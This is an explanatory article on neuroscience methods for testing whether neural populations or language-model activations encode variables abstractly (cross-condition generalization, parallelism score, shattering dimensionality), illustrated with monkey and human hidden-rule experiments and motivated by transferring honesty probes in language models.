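# Testing whether a model represents a concept abstractly: methods from systems neuroscience applied to honesty and harm

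## Background: what an abstract representation is and how it is measured

A group of neurons, or a layer of an artificial neural network, holds a variable in an *abstract format* when a simple decoder fitted to its activity in some situations also reads the variable better than chance in other situations. The definition comes from systems neuroscience, the study of how large groups of neurons work together. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, proposed the definition and ways of measuring abstraction for recordings from monkeys switching between two hidden rules. The measures use only lists of numbers as input, so researchers can also compute them on the internal activity of a language model.

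Whether a model represents honesty and harm abstractly matters in practice. An engineer who fits a detector to separate a model's honest answers from its dishonest ones on geography questions will also want to use it on medical advice, financial reports, and kinds of deception for which there are no labelled examples. That works only if the model's representation of dishonesty carries over from the first setting to the others, and there is no general reason to assume it does. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, showed that language models can learn parallel internal representations of a single concept, one for each way the training text presents it (the same facts in English and in Swahili, for instance). In small models, they found that early multilingual learning was almost entirely divided in this way. They did not study honesty, and the extreme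 case concerns small models. Still, a detector fitted to one of two parallel representations would not work on the other.

### Activity as points in a space

Recording from N neurons over a short period gives N firing rates. At each layer, a language model turns a piece of text into a list of N numbers, called its *activation* at that layer. Either list gives the coordinates of a point in N-dimensional space. Repeating the same situation in a neural recording experiment produces a cloud of points because neurons fire a little differently each time. In a language model, the cloud comes from using different texts of the same kind, such as many false statements about geography.

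A *condition* is one combination of values of the variables in an experiment. The example used from here on has two variables. Context, written c, is +1 or −1 according to which of two rules is in force, and value, written v, is +1 or −1 according to whether a correct response earns a reward. That makes four conditions and four clouds of points. The *geometry* of the representation is the arrangement of the clouds' centres. (Read "true or false" for context and "topic" for value, and the same algebra covers a lie detector.)

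A *linear decoder*, which AI papers call a linear probe, reads a variable from a point x by a weighted sum and a threshold:

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N − b

The decoder assigns one value of the variable to positive scores s and the other to negative scores. It divides the space with a flat boundary, and the weights w give the direction perpendicular to that boundary. Most studies that use these measures fit the decoder with a linear support vector machine, which searches for the boundary with the widest gap between the two training groups.

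Accuracy is the share of test points that fall on the correct side, and chance is 0.5 when the two groups are equally common. Studies of language models often report the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) instead, which is the probability that the decoder scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Chance is again 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the decoder tends to rank negative cases above positive ones. The AUROC does not depend on the threshold b, so when a decoder is tested in new conditions, a badly placed threshold can lower its accuracy but not its AUROC.

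A decoder can read any grouping of the conditions, even one without a name. A *dichotomy* divides the conditions into two groups of equal size. Four conditions have three dichotomies, eight have 35 and sixteen have 6,435. In the four-condition example, the three dichotomies are context, value and their *exclusive-or*, which separates the two conditions where c and v agree from the two where they differ.

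### What successful decoding leaves open

In ordinary decoding the experimenter mixes trials from all conditions, fits the decoder on some of them and tests it on the rest. High accuracy shows that the activity carries information about the variable. It shows very little about the format of that information, and the reason is a matter of counting. To separate m centres according to any labels yᵢ = ±1, it is enough to find weights and a threshold such that

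w·xᵢ − b = yᵢ for every condition i.

These are m equations in N + 1 unknowns. Unless the centres line up in some special way, a solution exists whenever N is at least m − 1, so seven dimensions are enough for eight conditions. A recording may have hundreds of neurons, and a layer of a language model has thousands of units. A decoder can therefore succeed on all 35 dichotomies, including those that correspond to nothing in the task, provided the noise is small relative to the distances between centres.

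A decoder can read out context even if each condition sits at a random place in activity space. Bernardi and colleagues used this case to separate decoding from abstraction. A random arrangement works like a lookup table, in which each condition has its own entry and knowing one entry for context 1 doesn't help find the other entries for that context. Testing the decoder on fresh trials can't reveal this, because those trials come from conditions that already have entries.

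### Cross-condition generalization performance

The remedy is to split the data by condition instead of by trial. Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues (2024), in *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*, explain it with coloured shapes. Fit a decoder to tell circles from triangles using red shapes only, then test it on blue ones. If activity moves in the same direction from circle to triangle whatever the colour, the decoder carries over. If the four stimuli sit at random places, it does not. The *cross-condition generalization performance*, or CCGP, is the average accuracy over the ways of leaving conditions out:

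CCGP = (1/|S|) · Σ (accuracy on the conditions left out in split s), summed over all splits s in S

Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, describe the procedure for language-model activations with eight conditions. They draw the same number of trials from each condition, 15 by default. Each dichotomy puts four conditions on each side, and they hold out one from each side, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 possible splits. For each split, they rescale every dimension using only the training trials, fit a linear support vector machine to the six remaining conditions, and measure its accuracy on the two held out. The CCGP of the dichotomy is the average of the 16 accuracies. They repeat the computation with fresh draws of trials to make the estimate more stable.

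The four-condition example shows what can happen. Put condition (c, v) at the point

x = (c, v, k·c·v).

The first coordinate encodes context (c) and the second encodes value (v). The third depends on their product, and k sets its strength. At k = 0 the four points form a flat square. As k grows, the two corners where c and v agree rise out of the plane and the other two sink below it.

Suppose we now fit a decoder for context on the rewarded conditions, v = +1, whose centres are (1, 1, k) and (−1, 1, −k). The boundary with the widest gap lies midway between the centres, perpendicular to the line joining them, so w = (1, 0, k) and b = 0. We then test the decoder on the unrewarded conditions. The point (1, −1, −k), from context +1, scores 1 − k², and the point (−1, −1, k), from context −1, scores −(1 − k²). Both scores have the correct sign when k is below 1. At k = 1 both points lie on the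 boundary and the decoder is at chance. Above 1 both are on the wrong side. Fitting on the unrewarded conditions and testing on the rewarded ones gives the same result, so without noise the CCGP for context is 1 below k = 1, 0.5 at k = 1 and 0 above it.

A decoder with a CCGP of 0 still provides information, because flipping its sign would make every answer correct. But a user who did not know about the flip would have a detector that is always wrong, which is worse than guessing.

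CCGP depends on which splits are used, so figures from papers with different designs are not directly comparable. Bernardi and colleagues allow one, two or three training conditions per side and note that larger training sets typically generalize better. Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024), in *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*, fix all the other variables at one setting, fit the decoder there and test it at every other setting. With eight conditions, this means training on one pair and testing on the other three. The calculation above follows their rule. With only four conditions, a rule that allows every possible split would also train on one diagonal of the square and test on the other. Both test points would then lie on the decoder's boundary, and even a perfect square would average 0.75. This problem does not arise with eight conditions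 at the corners of a cube and three training conditions per side, where all 16 splits score 1 without noise.

Neural recordings show that a variable can be decodable without having a high CCGP. Fascianelli and colleagues studied two monkeys that had to repeat or change their last response according to a visual cue, and that performed equally well. While the cue was on the screen, a decoder could read almost all 35 dichotomies from the first monkey's prefrontal cortex, including the rule, but the rule's CCGP was at chance. The shape of the cue had the highest CCGP. In the second monkey, the rule had the highest CCGP and shape was at chance. Reaction times showed a matching difference that nobody had looked for, varying with shape in the first monkey and with the rule in the second.

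Transfer between conditions can also develop with practice. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* (2026), blue versus green signalled context in one set of stimuli, and pink versus khaki did in another. Early in learning, a cell's selectivity for context in one set did not predict its selectivity in the other (a correlation of −0.15, not significant). By the end of learning, the correlation was 0.37, and a decoder fitted on either set worked on the other.

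### The parallelism score

CCGP depends on the noise and on the decoder as well as on the arrangement of the centres. The *parallelism score*, or PS, depends on the centres alone. The *coding direction* of a variable is the direction in which activity moves when that variable changes value and the others stay put. In the example, context's coding direction is

(1, 1, k) − (−1, 1, −k) = (2, 0, 2k) when v = +1, and
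(1, −1, −k) − (−1, −1, k) = (2, 0, −2k) when v = −1.

The PS is the cosine of the angle between them:

PS = (4 − 4k²) / (4 + 4k²) = (1 − k²) / (1 + k²)

At k = 0 the two directions are parallel and the PS is 1. The PS falls to 0.6 at k = 0.5 and to 0 at k = 1, where the directions are perpendicular. At k = 2 the PS is −0.6, and the angle between the directions is about 127 degrees. The numerator of the PS is 1 − k², the same quantity that determined whether the decoder carried over.

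Any four centres, including those in the example, can be written as a + c·u + v·r + c·v·z, where a is a common offset, u is the effect of context, r is the effect of value and z is the interaction between the two, each a fixed list of numbers. The coding directions for context at the two values are 2(u + z) and 2(u − z), and their cosine is negative exactly when z is longer than u. So the code for a variable reverses between two settings when its interaction with the setting is larger than the effect the settings share. If the centres are placed at random, u and z are about equally long and the cosine is close to 0.

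With eight conditions there are four coding directions per dichotomy and six pairs of directions to compare, and the PS averages the six cosines. This raises the question of which condition on one side to pair with which on the other. Alleman and colleagues pair conditions that agree on every other variable, as the calculation above did. Bernardi and colleagues did not want to assume that they knew the right pairing, so they compute the average for every possible pairing, 24 of them for eight conditions, and report the largest:

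PS = max over pairings P of the average of cos θᵢⱼ(P) over all pairs i < j

Zeng and Wang do the same. Taking the maximum is reasonable for testing whether any parallel structure exists, but it hides reversals. With four conditions there are two pairings. The alternative pairing joins (1, 1, k) to (−1, −1, k) and (1, −1, −k) to (−1, 1, −k), and its coding directions, (2, 2, 0) and (2, −2, 0), are perpendicular for every k. At k = 2 the original pairing scores −0.6 and the alternative scores 0, so the maximum is 0 and a reversed code looks like an unrelated one. An experimenter who suspects a reversal can avoid this by fixing the pairing in advance.

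A high PS usually goes with a high CCGP, but Bernardi and colleagues list several cases where it may not. In one, the four conditions form a skewed parallelogram instead of a rectangle. If they lie at (c + s·v, v), where context c and value v are each ±1, context's coding direction is (2, 0) at both values, so the PS is 1 for any skew s. A decoder fitted on the rewarded conditions has its threshold at s, midway between 1 + s and −1 + s. The unrewarded conditions have first coordinates 1 − s and −1 − s. Once s exceeds 0.5, both fall below the threshold, and accuracy drops to 0.5. The AUROC on these two conditions is still 1, because the decoder scores context +1 above context −1. A few labelled examples from the new setting are enough to correct the threshold, whereas a reversed detector needs its sign flipped and a detector in the random arrangement has to be replaced.

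Parallel directions also help little when the test conditions are much closer together than the training conditions, because ordinary noise then pushes trials across the boundary. Noise that spreads unevenly across directions can also tilt the fitted boundary away from the direction that joins the centres, and the PS does not measure this tilt.

### Shattering dimensionality

The *shattering dimensionality*, or SD, is the accuracy of a linear decoder averaged over all dichotomies:

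SD = (1/D) · Σ (decoding accuracy for dichotomy d), summed over all D dichotomies

To compute the shattering dimensionality (SD), an experimenter lists the dichotomies, trains and tests a decoder for each, and averages the test accuracies. As in ordinary decoding, both the training and test data include trials from every condition. A high SD means that a simple readout could use the same activity for many different tasks. The name is slightly misleading because SD is an accuracy, not a number of dimensions.

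Three arrangements of the four conditions show how SD and CCGP come apart. The figures leave noise between centres out of account.

| Arrangement | Decoding context | Decoding value | Decoding exclusive-or | SD | CCGP for context | CCGP for value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 1 | 1 |
| Two clusters, one per context | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Random points, many dimensions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

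In the clustered arrangement, the two conditions of each context coincide, so a decoder for context generalizes perfectly, but no other dichotomy can be decoded. In the random arrangement, every dichotomy can be decoded, but no decoder generalizes. In the square arrangement, decoders for both variables generalize, but one dichotomy cannot be decoded.

That dichotomy is the exclusive-or, and a short argument shows why no linear decoder can read it from a square. The two diagonals of a square cross at their common midpoint, so (1, 1) + (−1, −1) = (1, −1) + (−1, 1). A linear score adds up in the same way. The scores of the two corners where c and v agree therefore have the same sum as the scores of the two corners where they differ. A decoder for exclusive-or would need the first sum to be positive and the second negative, which is impossible. (A line that cuts off one corner does get three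 of the four right. But a support vector machine gains nothing by choosing it: on the noise-free square its best solution has every weight at zero, hence the 0.5 in the table.)

When k is above 0, the third coordinate is +k on one diagonal and −k on the other, so a horizontal plane separates the two diagonals, and all three dichotomies are decodable if there is no noise. For k between 0 and 1, the SD is therefore 1, and the CCGP for context and for value is also 1. Bernardi and colleagues emphasize such distorted squares because they show that a brain area's representation can support generalization while keeping many different dichotomies decodable.

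With noise, accuracy changes gradually instead of in these steps. If each cloud spreads equally in all directions with a standard deviation of 1, and there are plenty of training trials, the accuracies can be calculated from the normal distribution. This standard deviation equals the distance from each cloud's centre to the plane midway between the two contexts.

| k | PS, value held fixed | CCGP for context, no noise | CCGP for context, with noise | Ordinary decoding of context, with noise | SD, with noise |
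|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 2 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.84 | 0.89 |

Ordinary decoding of context stays at 0.84 in every row, so an experimenter who looked only at that column could not tell a code that transfers perfectly from one that reverses.

The square is also the simplest *factorized representation*, in which each variable has its own coding direction, unchanged by the values of the others. In the earlier notation, the interaction z is zero. Individual units don't each have to code a single variable. If one unit responds to c + v and another to c − v, the four points still form a square, rotated by 45 degrees, and a linear decoder works equally well. An abstract format is a weaker property than factorization. For example, at k = 0.5 a decoder for context generalizes even though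 the coding direction of context tilts one way for rewarded conditions and the other way for unrewarded ones.

Some interaction can help a brain keep track of which value belongs to which item. Johnston, Fine and colleagues (2023), in *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization*, studied monkeys choosing between a gamble on the left of a screen and one on the right. The monkeys had to keep track of which value belonged to which side. A purely factorized code cannot do this for two offers at once, because "high on the left plus low on the right" and "low on the left plus high on the right" add up to the same activity. This is the same identity that prevents linear decoding of the exclusive-or. Johnston and colleagues describe the four conditions as a rectangle plus a displacement of each corner into further dimensions. In their theory, a larger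 displacement makes a decoder less likely to mix up the pairs but more likely to make errors when it is applied to a new position, while a longer rectangle reduces those generalization errors. In all five reward-related areas they examined, the coding directions of value for left and right offers were less well aligned than noise alone could explain. In four of the five, they were still more aligned than perpendicular directions would be. This evidence suggests that intermediate values of k are normal in these areas.

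The effect of displacing the corners of the square also depends on the directions in which they move. If each corner moves a distance p at right angles to the square and to the other corners' displacements, the cosine between context's coding directions is 2/(2 + p²), which shrinks towards 0 as p grows but never becomes negative. For the coding direction to reverse, the displacements must be correlated across corners, as they are along the third coordinate of the example.

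### What counts as chance

All of these scores need a baseline computed from data that lack only the property being measured. For ordinary decoding, that property is any relation between activity and condition, so the experimenter shuffles the labels across trials, refits and retests the decoder, and repeats this many times. The shuffled accuracies scatter around 0.5, and a common convention is to treat a real accuracy as significant if it lies more than two standard deviations from 0.5. Bernardi and colleagues also use a shuffle for the PS. A baseline of 0 would be too low, because the largest of 24 averages tends to be positive even when the data have no structure.

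Shuffling the labels is too weak a control for CCGP. A shuffle destroys all information about the conditions, but a high CCGP can also arise when the conditions are perfectly distinct and happen to lie in a favourable arrangement. When the conditions form compact clouds that are far apart, all the trials of a left-out condition tend to fall on the same side of the boundary, so a single split can score close to 0 or 1 by luck. Random arrangements average 0.5, as shuffled labels do, but their scores vary much more.

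Bernardi and colleagues therefore built a geometric null model. They move each cloud to a random position, rescaling the positions so that the total variance among the centres matches the data. They also permute the neuron labels separately within each condition, which randomly reorients each cloud but preserves its shape. Computing the CCGP on many such arrangements gives the range of values that decodable but unstructured conditions can produce. Where both kinds of null model apply, they use the one with the larger spread. Fascianelli and colleagues also keep the clouds and shuffle the axes separately for each condition, repeating this 100 times. Zeng and Wang use this kind of shuffle for both CCGP and PS in language models.

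Bernardi and colleagues warn against using the other dichotomies as the baseline and calling a variable abstract because it outscores most of the 35. The dichotomies share conditions, so their scores are correlated, and they all describe the same arrangement of points. Comparing them can rank variables within a data set but cannot replace a baseline computed from data without structure.

The choice of null model matters most for surprising results, such as a CCGP below 0.5. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position and gaze* (2026) reports one from human recordings. The researchers fitted a decoder to tell left from right on a screen using activity related to the person's own position, then applied it to activity related to the position of prey. The CCGP was 0.73 for the prey that the person had chosen to chase and 0.32 for the prey not chosen.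 The researchers interpret the 0.32 as an inverted decoding axis, the counterpart of k above 1 in the example. Both figures lay far outside the range from shuffled labels (p < 0.001), which rules out an absence of information. The geometric null would test whether conditions at random positions could also produce a CCGP of 0.32, and would probably have given a wider range.

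## Monkeys switching between two hidden rules

Bernardi and colleagues developed their measures to analyse recordings from two male rhesus monkeys. The monkeys knew four images well, but the correct responses to them depended on which of two sets of rules was in force, and the monkeys had to work out which. The set in force is the *context*. The context is a demanding test of abstraction because no sight, sound or movement identifies it. The only thing trials of one context have in common is that they mostly follow one another.

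### The task

A trial began when the monkey held down a button and kept its eyes on the screen for 400 milliseconds. One of four fractal images then appeared for half a second. For two of the images, the correct response was to release the button soon after the image disappeared, and for the other two it was to keep holding. Correct responses to two of the four images earned a drop of liquid. Correct responses to the other two earned nothing, but a mistake on those led to a short time-out and a repeat of the trial, so the monkeys still had a reason to get them right.

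After a random 50 to 70 trials, the context changed without warning. The correct action flipped for every image, while the reward changed for only two of the four, which kept action and reward independent of each other. This table gives one assignment that meets these requirements:

| Image | Context 1 | Context 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | release, reward | hold, reward |
| B | hold, reward | release, no reward |
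| C | release, no reward | hold, no reward |
| D | hold, no reward | release, reward |

Four images in two contexts make eight conditions, one for each combination of context, value (reward or no reward) and action. These conditions have 35 dichotomies. Context, value and action are three of them, and most of the others have no natural name. In each context in the table, A and C call for the same action, and B and D call for the other. The dichotomy "A or C" versus "B or D", which will matter below, is therefore the exclusive-or of context and action.

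(The context was not completely hidden. On a tenth of trials a coloured frame marked it, though never in the first five trials after a switch. Bernardi and colleagues left those trials out of every analysis.)

On the first trial after a switch, the monkeys did worse than chance, as expected if they were still following the old rules. They responded correctly more often than chance the first time each of the other three images appeared in the new context. They had inferred from one image that the rules for the others had changed too. If they had learned eight separate associations, they would have repeated the mistake on each of those images. Their accuracy later settled at about 90%.

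Bernardi and colleagues point out that a large look-up table of possible trial sequences would produce the same choices. One entry might be "release was wrong for A, and now B appears", paired with its own correct action. No entry would need to include context, so the monkeys' behaviour does not show how their brains represented it.

### Many decodable variables, few abstract ones

The researchers recorded 1,378 neurons: 629 in the hippocampus, a structure central to memory, 335 in the anterior cingulate cortex and 414 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. The last two are frontal areas where earlier studies had found signals related to rules. Only a small number of these neurons were active under the electrodes at the same time. To obtain the activity of a whole population, the researchers took each neuron's spike count from a randomly chosen trial of a given condition and combined the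 counts into one artificial trial. This procedure ignores any tendency of neurons to fluctuate together, so it can misjudge the shape of the clouds of points. (A language model needs no such step, because every unit is available for every input.)

The first analysis covered the 900 milliseconds ending just after the next image appeared, before a visual response could reach these areas, with conditions defined by the previous trial. Ordinary decoders could read most of the 35 dichotomies in all three areas. For CCGP, the researchers trained decoders on three conditions from each side of a dichotomy and tested them on the fourth from each side. Few dichotomies scored above chance, and the variables that defined the task scored highest. A second analysis covered the 900 milliseconds starting just after the image appeared, with conditions defined by the current trial.

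| | Hippocampus | Anterior cingulate | Dorsolateral prefrontal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD before the image | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Abstract before the image | context, value | context, value, action | context, value, action |
| SD after the image | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Abstract after the image | context, value, action | value, action; context weakly at most | value, action |

Before the image, a decoder could read the previous action from the hippocampus, but the action's CCGP was not above chance.

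A perfectly factorized code would also give context, value and action high CCGP. To test whether such a code could explain the recordings, Bernardi and colleagues placed eight simulated clouds at the corners of a box. They adjusted the lengths of the box's sides until the CCGP of the three variables matched the data, computed the SD, and repeated this 100 times for each area. The SD of the real recordings was higher than in every simulation, by more than ten times the spread among the simulations. The recorded geometry must therefore include distortions of the box that make additional dichotomies decodable without destroying generalization for context, value and action.

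A simpler test of whether conditions of the same context lie close together would have missed much of this. The researchers divided the average distance between conditions of different contexts by the average distance between conditions of the same context. By this index, context stood out only in the hippocampus. To see how the index can fail, suppose that the four conditions of each context form a square with sides of length 2, and that the two squares face each other at a distance of 1. The average distance is about 2.28 within a context and 2.12 between contexts, so the index is 0.93, which suggests no grouping by context. Yet a flat boundary halfway between the squares separates the contexts perfectly, and a decoder trained on three conditions from each context would find it if there were no noise.

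The abstract format did not depend on a few specialized cells either. Most neurons carried a mixture of context, value and action. When Bernardi and colleagues removed the most specialized neurons from the analysis, CCGP fell about as fast as when they removed the neurons with the largest decoding weights overall. When they analysed each monkey separately, decoding was weaker in the one with fewer recorded neurons, but both monkeys represented several variables abstractly at the same time.

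### Context after the image appears

The difference between decoding and abstraction was clearest after the image appeared. An ordinary decoder could then read context from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 0.9 accuracy, but cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) for context was at chance. In the anterior cingulate before the image appeared, ordinary accuracy was also about 0.9, but CCGP was about 0.8.

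At this point in the trial, the monkeys had to combine the image with the context. Because the correct action flips for every image when the context changes, action is the exclusive-or of context and image pair (A or C versus B or D). A linear readout cannot compute an exclusive-or from a factorized code, so some part of the brain has to mix the two inputs nonlinearly. Bernardi and colleagues suggest this mixing could raise the dimensionality and lower the CCGP for context. The rise in SD from 0.75 to 0.89 fits their suggestion. They could not test it directly because the action became decodable almost as soon as the image did, which left too little data from the moment of decision.

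In this task, context, action and image pair are linked so that each is the exclusive-or of the other two. When neural activity mostly reflects the image and the planned action, context is therefore the exclusive-or of two strongly coded variables. Suppose the eight conditions lie at the corners of a cube whose axes are action, image pair and value. Leaving out one condition from each context tilts the fitted boundary away from the missing corners, so both fall on the wrong side and the CCGP for context is below chance. Adding a separate coordinate for context raises the CCGP, which passes through chance (0.5) at some intermediate strength of that coordinate. A CCGP at chance could therefore come from this orderly arrangement as well as from conditions at random positions.

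The change over time differed between brain areas. In the hippocampus, context stayed in an abstract format more strongly after the image appeared. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, context was abstract before the image appeared but not afterwards. A statement that a brain area represents a variable abstractly is therefore incomplete without the time of measurement.

### Errors and the question of cause

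If the geometry of context helps the monkeys choose, it should be weaker when they choose wrongly. Bernardi and colleagues tested this in the interval just before the image appeared, the last point at which context could be ready for use. They trained the decoders only on correct trials, then tested them on other correct trials and on error trials, using 180 neurons from each area. Because errors were rare, the CCGP analysis included neurons with as few as two error trials for a condition. The table shows how much lower each score was on error trials than on correct trials, with one standard deviation.

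| Area | Fall in CCGP for context | Fall in ordinary decoding of context |
|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | 0.107 ± 0.038 | 0.069 ± 0.108 |
| Anterior cingulate | 0.065 ± 0.031 | 0.053 ± 0.098 |
| Dorsolateral prefrontal | 0.069 ± 0.030 | 0.063 ± 0.090 |

All three falls in CCGP were statistically significant, and none of the falls in ordinary decoding was. Bernardi and colleagues conclude that the geometry of context relates specifically to performance, but the table supports a weaker conclusion. The falls in ordinary decoding were 65% to 91% as large as those in CCGP, and the main difference is that their estimates were about three times as uncertain. The difference in significance therefore does not show that the falls themselves differ. The results are also compatible with a context signal that is weaker in every respect on error trials.

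Even a clear difference would have been only a correlation. Tiredness or distraction may disturb a monkey's context signal and also make it press the wrong button, without the disturbed signal causing the error. To show that the geometry affects choices, an experimenter would have to change the geometry while keeping the amount of information about context the same, and see whether the choices change.

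Interventions in other experiments provide only partial evidence about whether geometry affects behavior. In *Neuronal Computation Underlying Inferential Reasoning in Humans and Mice*, silencing part of the hippocampus made mice worse at choices that required inference. This shows that the region is involved, but not what role its geometry plays. In *Cerebellar output shapes cortical preparatory activity during motor adaptation*, high-frequency stimulation did alter the geometry, raising the dimensionality of cortical activity and lowering its CCGP. But stimulation can change much else in the cortex at the same time, and the experiment used a movement task.

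There is also evidence that animals sometimes respond correctly before a shared code appears in the area under study. *Perirhinal cortex learns a predictive map of the task environment* describes mice that responded correctly to a new rewarded combination of stimuli in the first session. The activity pattern for the new combination was at first distinct from the pattern for the familiar one, and the two became similar only after about four sessions. Another region may have supported the early choices. Correct behaviour in a new situation therefore does not prove that a particular population of neurons already has an abstract code.

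### Two monkeys with different geometries

Bernardi and colleagues pooled data across animals for their main analyses, which assumes that the animals solve the task in similar ways. The two monkeys that Fascianelli and colleagues studied solved their task differently from each other. After a vertical grey rectangle or a yellow square, the monkey had to look at the same target as last time. After a horizontal grey rectangle or a purple square, it had to look at the other one. The correct response therefore depended on the rule (same target or other target) and the previous response, not on whether the cue was a rectangle or a square.

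Both monkeys' brains contained information about both shape and rule, so the contrast described in the background section, with shape abstract in the first monkey and the rule in the second, was not absolute. In the first monkey, the rule became abstract after the cue disappeared. In the second, a linear decoder could not read shape from all eight conditions together, but it could separate the shapes in pairs of conditions after the researchers reduced the noise. SD was higher in the first monkey, which fits a strategy closer to a look-up table.

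Electrode location probably does not explain the difference between the monkeys. The recordings from the second monkey came only from the upper part of the area, whereas those from the first also covered the lower part. But when Fascianelli and colleagues restricted the first monkey's data to the upper part, decoding accuracies were similar to those from all its neurons.

The match between each monkey's geometry and its reaction times is suggestive, but the differences in reaction time were small and only two monkeys were tested. If each monkey's reaction times had been equally likely to follow shape or rule, both monkeys would have matched their geometry by chance one time in four. The effect of the rule on the first monkey's reaction times was also borderline significant (p = 0.05), so the rule may have affected them.

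To get a larger sample, the researchers trained 80 recurrent neural networks, which carry activity forward from one time step to the next, on a version of the task. The networks had the same design but different starting weights and trial sequences, and training stopped once a network got at least 90% of its completed trials right. Networks that needed more training tended to have a lower CCGP for shape relative to rule, with a correlation of −0.48 between this difference and the amount of training. Fascianelli and colleagues suggest that fast learners largely keep the shape code that comes in with the input, while longer training reshapes the activity around the rule. The second monkey had in fact needed more training than the first, because it tended to repeat its last response.

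Across the networks, the difference in CCGP also had a correlation of 0.39 with the corresponding difference in reaction times. This accounts for about 15% of the variation, so geometry only partly predicted how a network behaved. The results do show that equal accuracy on a task is compatible with very different internal arrangements. The researchers expect the second monkey would have learned new cues for the old rules faster than the first, but they did not test this.

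### From eight conditions to new situations

CCGP tests the decoder on conditions it was not trained on, but both of Bernardi and colleagues' monkeys had seen all eight trial types many times before the recordings began. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge this and assume that generalization to conditions new to the decoder is a good proxy for generalization to situations new to the animal, as long as the new situations are not too different from familiar ones. They also describe a test in which an experimenter would pair each context with a new cue, show that cue with three of the context's four conditions, and see whether the monkey extends it to the fourth without further training. Their recordings do not include such a test.

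The decoder's task was also easier than "new conditions" may suggest. When the researchers left out one condition per context, the remaining six always included the left-out actions and reward outcomes in other combinations. In 12 of the 16 splits, they also included each left-out image in its other context. In the other four, both left-out conditions had the same image, so the decoder was not trained on that image. A high CCGP for context therefore mainly shows that the code generalizes to new combinations of familiar elements. It is weaker evidence about images that the monkeys had never seen, and no evidence about a third set of rules.

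Because each context lasted for dozens of trials, slow drift in firing rates could also be mistaken for a context signal. If the context switches only a few times in a session, drift can look like a context signal shared by all conditions, which is what CCGP detects. Drift is an unlikely explanation here because each experiment contained many switches, so most of it should average out. Drift over many minutes also would not readily explain why the representation of context in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex stopped being abstract after an image appeared and was abstract again before the next one.

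Experiments that introduce new stimuli come closer to the ordinary meaning of "abstract". In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, monkeys first learned which combinations of colour and shape predicted a reward, then were shown two new colours that played the same roles as the old ones. In their first three sessions with the new colours, they were better at abandoning unrewarded trials than they had been in their first three sessions with the original colours. The neural code for the combination that predicted reward transferred between the colour sets from the start. The code for context transferred only with practice, although context was equally decodable early and late.

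That early transfer needs careful interpretation, because expecting a reward or preparing to act can produce a shared signal whatever the stimuli. The researchers raise this problem and avoid it for context by measuring activity before the shape appeared, when the monkeys could not yet predict the reward. Bernardi and colleagues similarly guard against it by balancing value and action across contexts.

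Recordings that start after training cannot show how such a code arises. In *Neural representations supporting generalization under continual learning*, Kimmel, Stachenfeld and colleagues write that these recordings give evidence of the product of abstraction but not the process. *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference* (2024) addresses this gap with recordings from people.

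The choice of conditions can also change the conclusion about a single population of neurons. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, a decoder for where a person was looking generalized to the person's own position on the screen and to the position of the prey they were chasing. It did not generalize to the position of the prey they had chosen not to chase, where its CCGP was 0.44. Without the unchosen prey, the experiment would not have shown that the gaze code generalizes to only some positions.

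## The same hidden-rule task in people and in language models

People can work out the rules of a hidden-rule task in a single sitting, without the monkeys' long training. *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference* reports on 17 epilepsy patients who tried to do so while electrodes, implanted to find where their seizures began, recorded single neurons. The first author's doctoral thesis, *A Study on the Content, Format, and Implementation of Neural Representations* (Courellis, 2025), describes the experiment at length.

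### Single neurons in patients learning the rules

In each session a patient saw four images (a person, a macaque, a fruit and a car) and answered each one by pressing a left or right button. A correct press earned 25 or 5 cents, and a wrong one earned nothing. Every 15 to 32 trials the context changed without warning, which reversed the correct button for all four images. As in the monkey task, there were eight conditions, one for each combination of context, response and reward. Every session used new images, so the patients had to learn the associations again.

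As with the monkeys, the sign of inference is a correct answer to an image that has not yet appeared in the new context. The researchers looked at the first such image after the initial error that follows each switch. They classed a session as showing inference if accuracy on those trials was significantly above chance across the session. They dropped six of the 42 sessions because the patients were at chance even on ordinary trials, which left 22 sessions with inference and 14 without. In both groups of sessions, the patients answered well by the end of each block, so the groups differ in how the patients handled a switch.

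The 36 sessions yielded 2,694 neurons in six brain areas. As in the monkey study, the researchers combined separately recorded neurons into one artificial population. They used equal numbers of neurons from the two groups of sessions. The table shows which variables had above-chance CCGP in sessions with inference, from 0.2 to 1.2 seconds after an image appeared. "Image pair" separates the two images that share one correct button from the two that share the other.

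| Area | Neurons | Variables in an abstract format |
|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | 494 | context, image pair |
| Amygdala | 889 | image pair (also without inference) |
| Ventromedial prefrontal cortex | 463 | image pair |
| Dorsal anterior cingulate cortex | 310 | none (context readable only before the image) |
| Pre-supplementary motor area | 269 | response |
| Ventral temporal cortex | 269 | groupings of the images (also without inference) |

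In the hippocampus, the CCGP for context exceeded the geometric null in sessions with inference (p = 0.02) but not in sessions without it (p = 0.51). For image pair, the p-values were 0.0011 and 0.17. The shattering dimensionality (SD) rose from 0.57 to 0.62. During the second before the image appeared, context was the only variable in an abstract format, and only in sessions with inference.

A p-value of 0.02 is moderate evidence because the researchers tested several named variables in each of six areas. The number of neurons can't explain why the hippocampus stood out from the amygdala, which contributed almost twice as many. It may partly explain why the hippocampus stood out from the two frontal lobe areas that contributed about 300 neurons or fewer.

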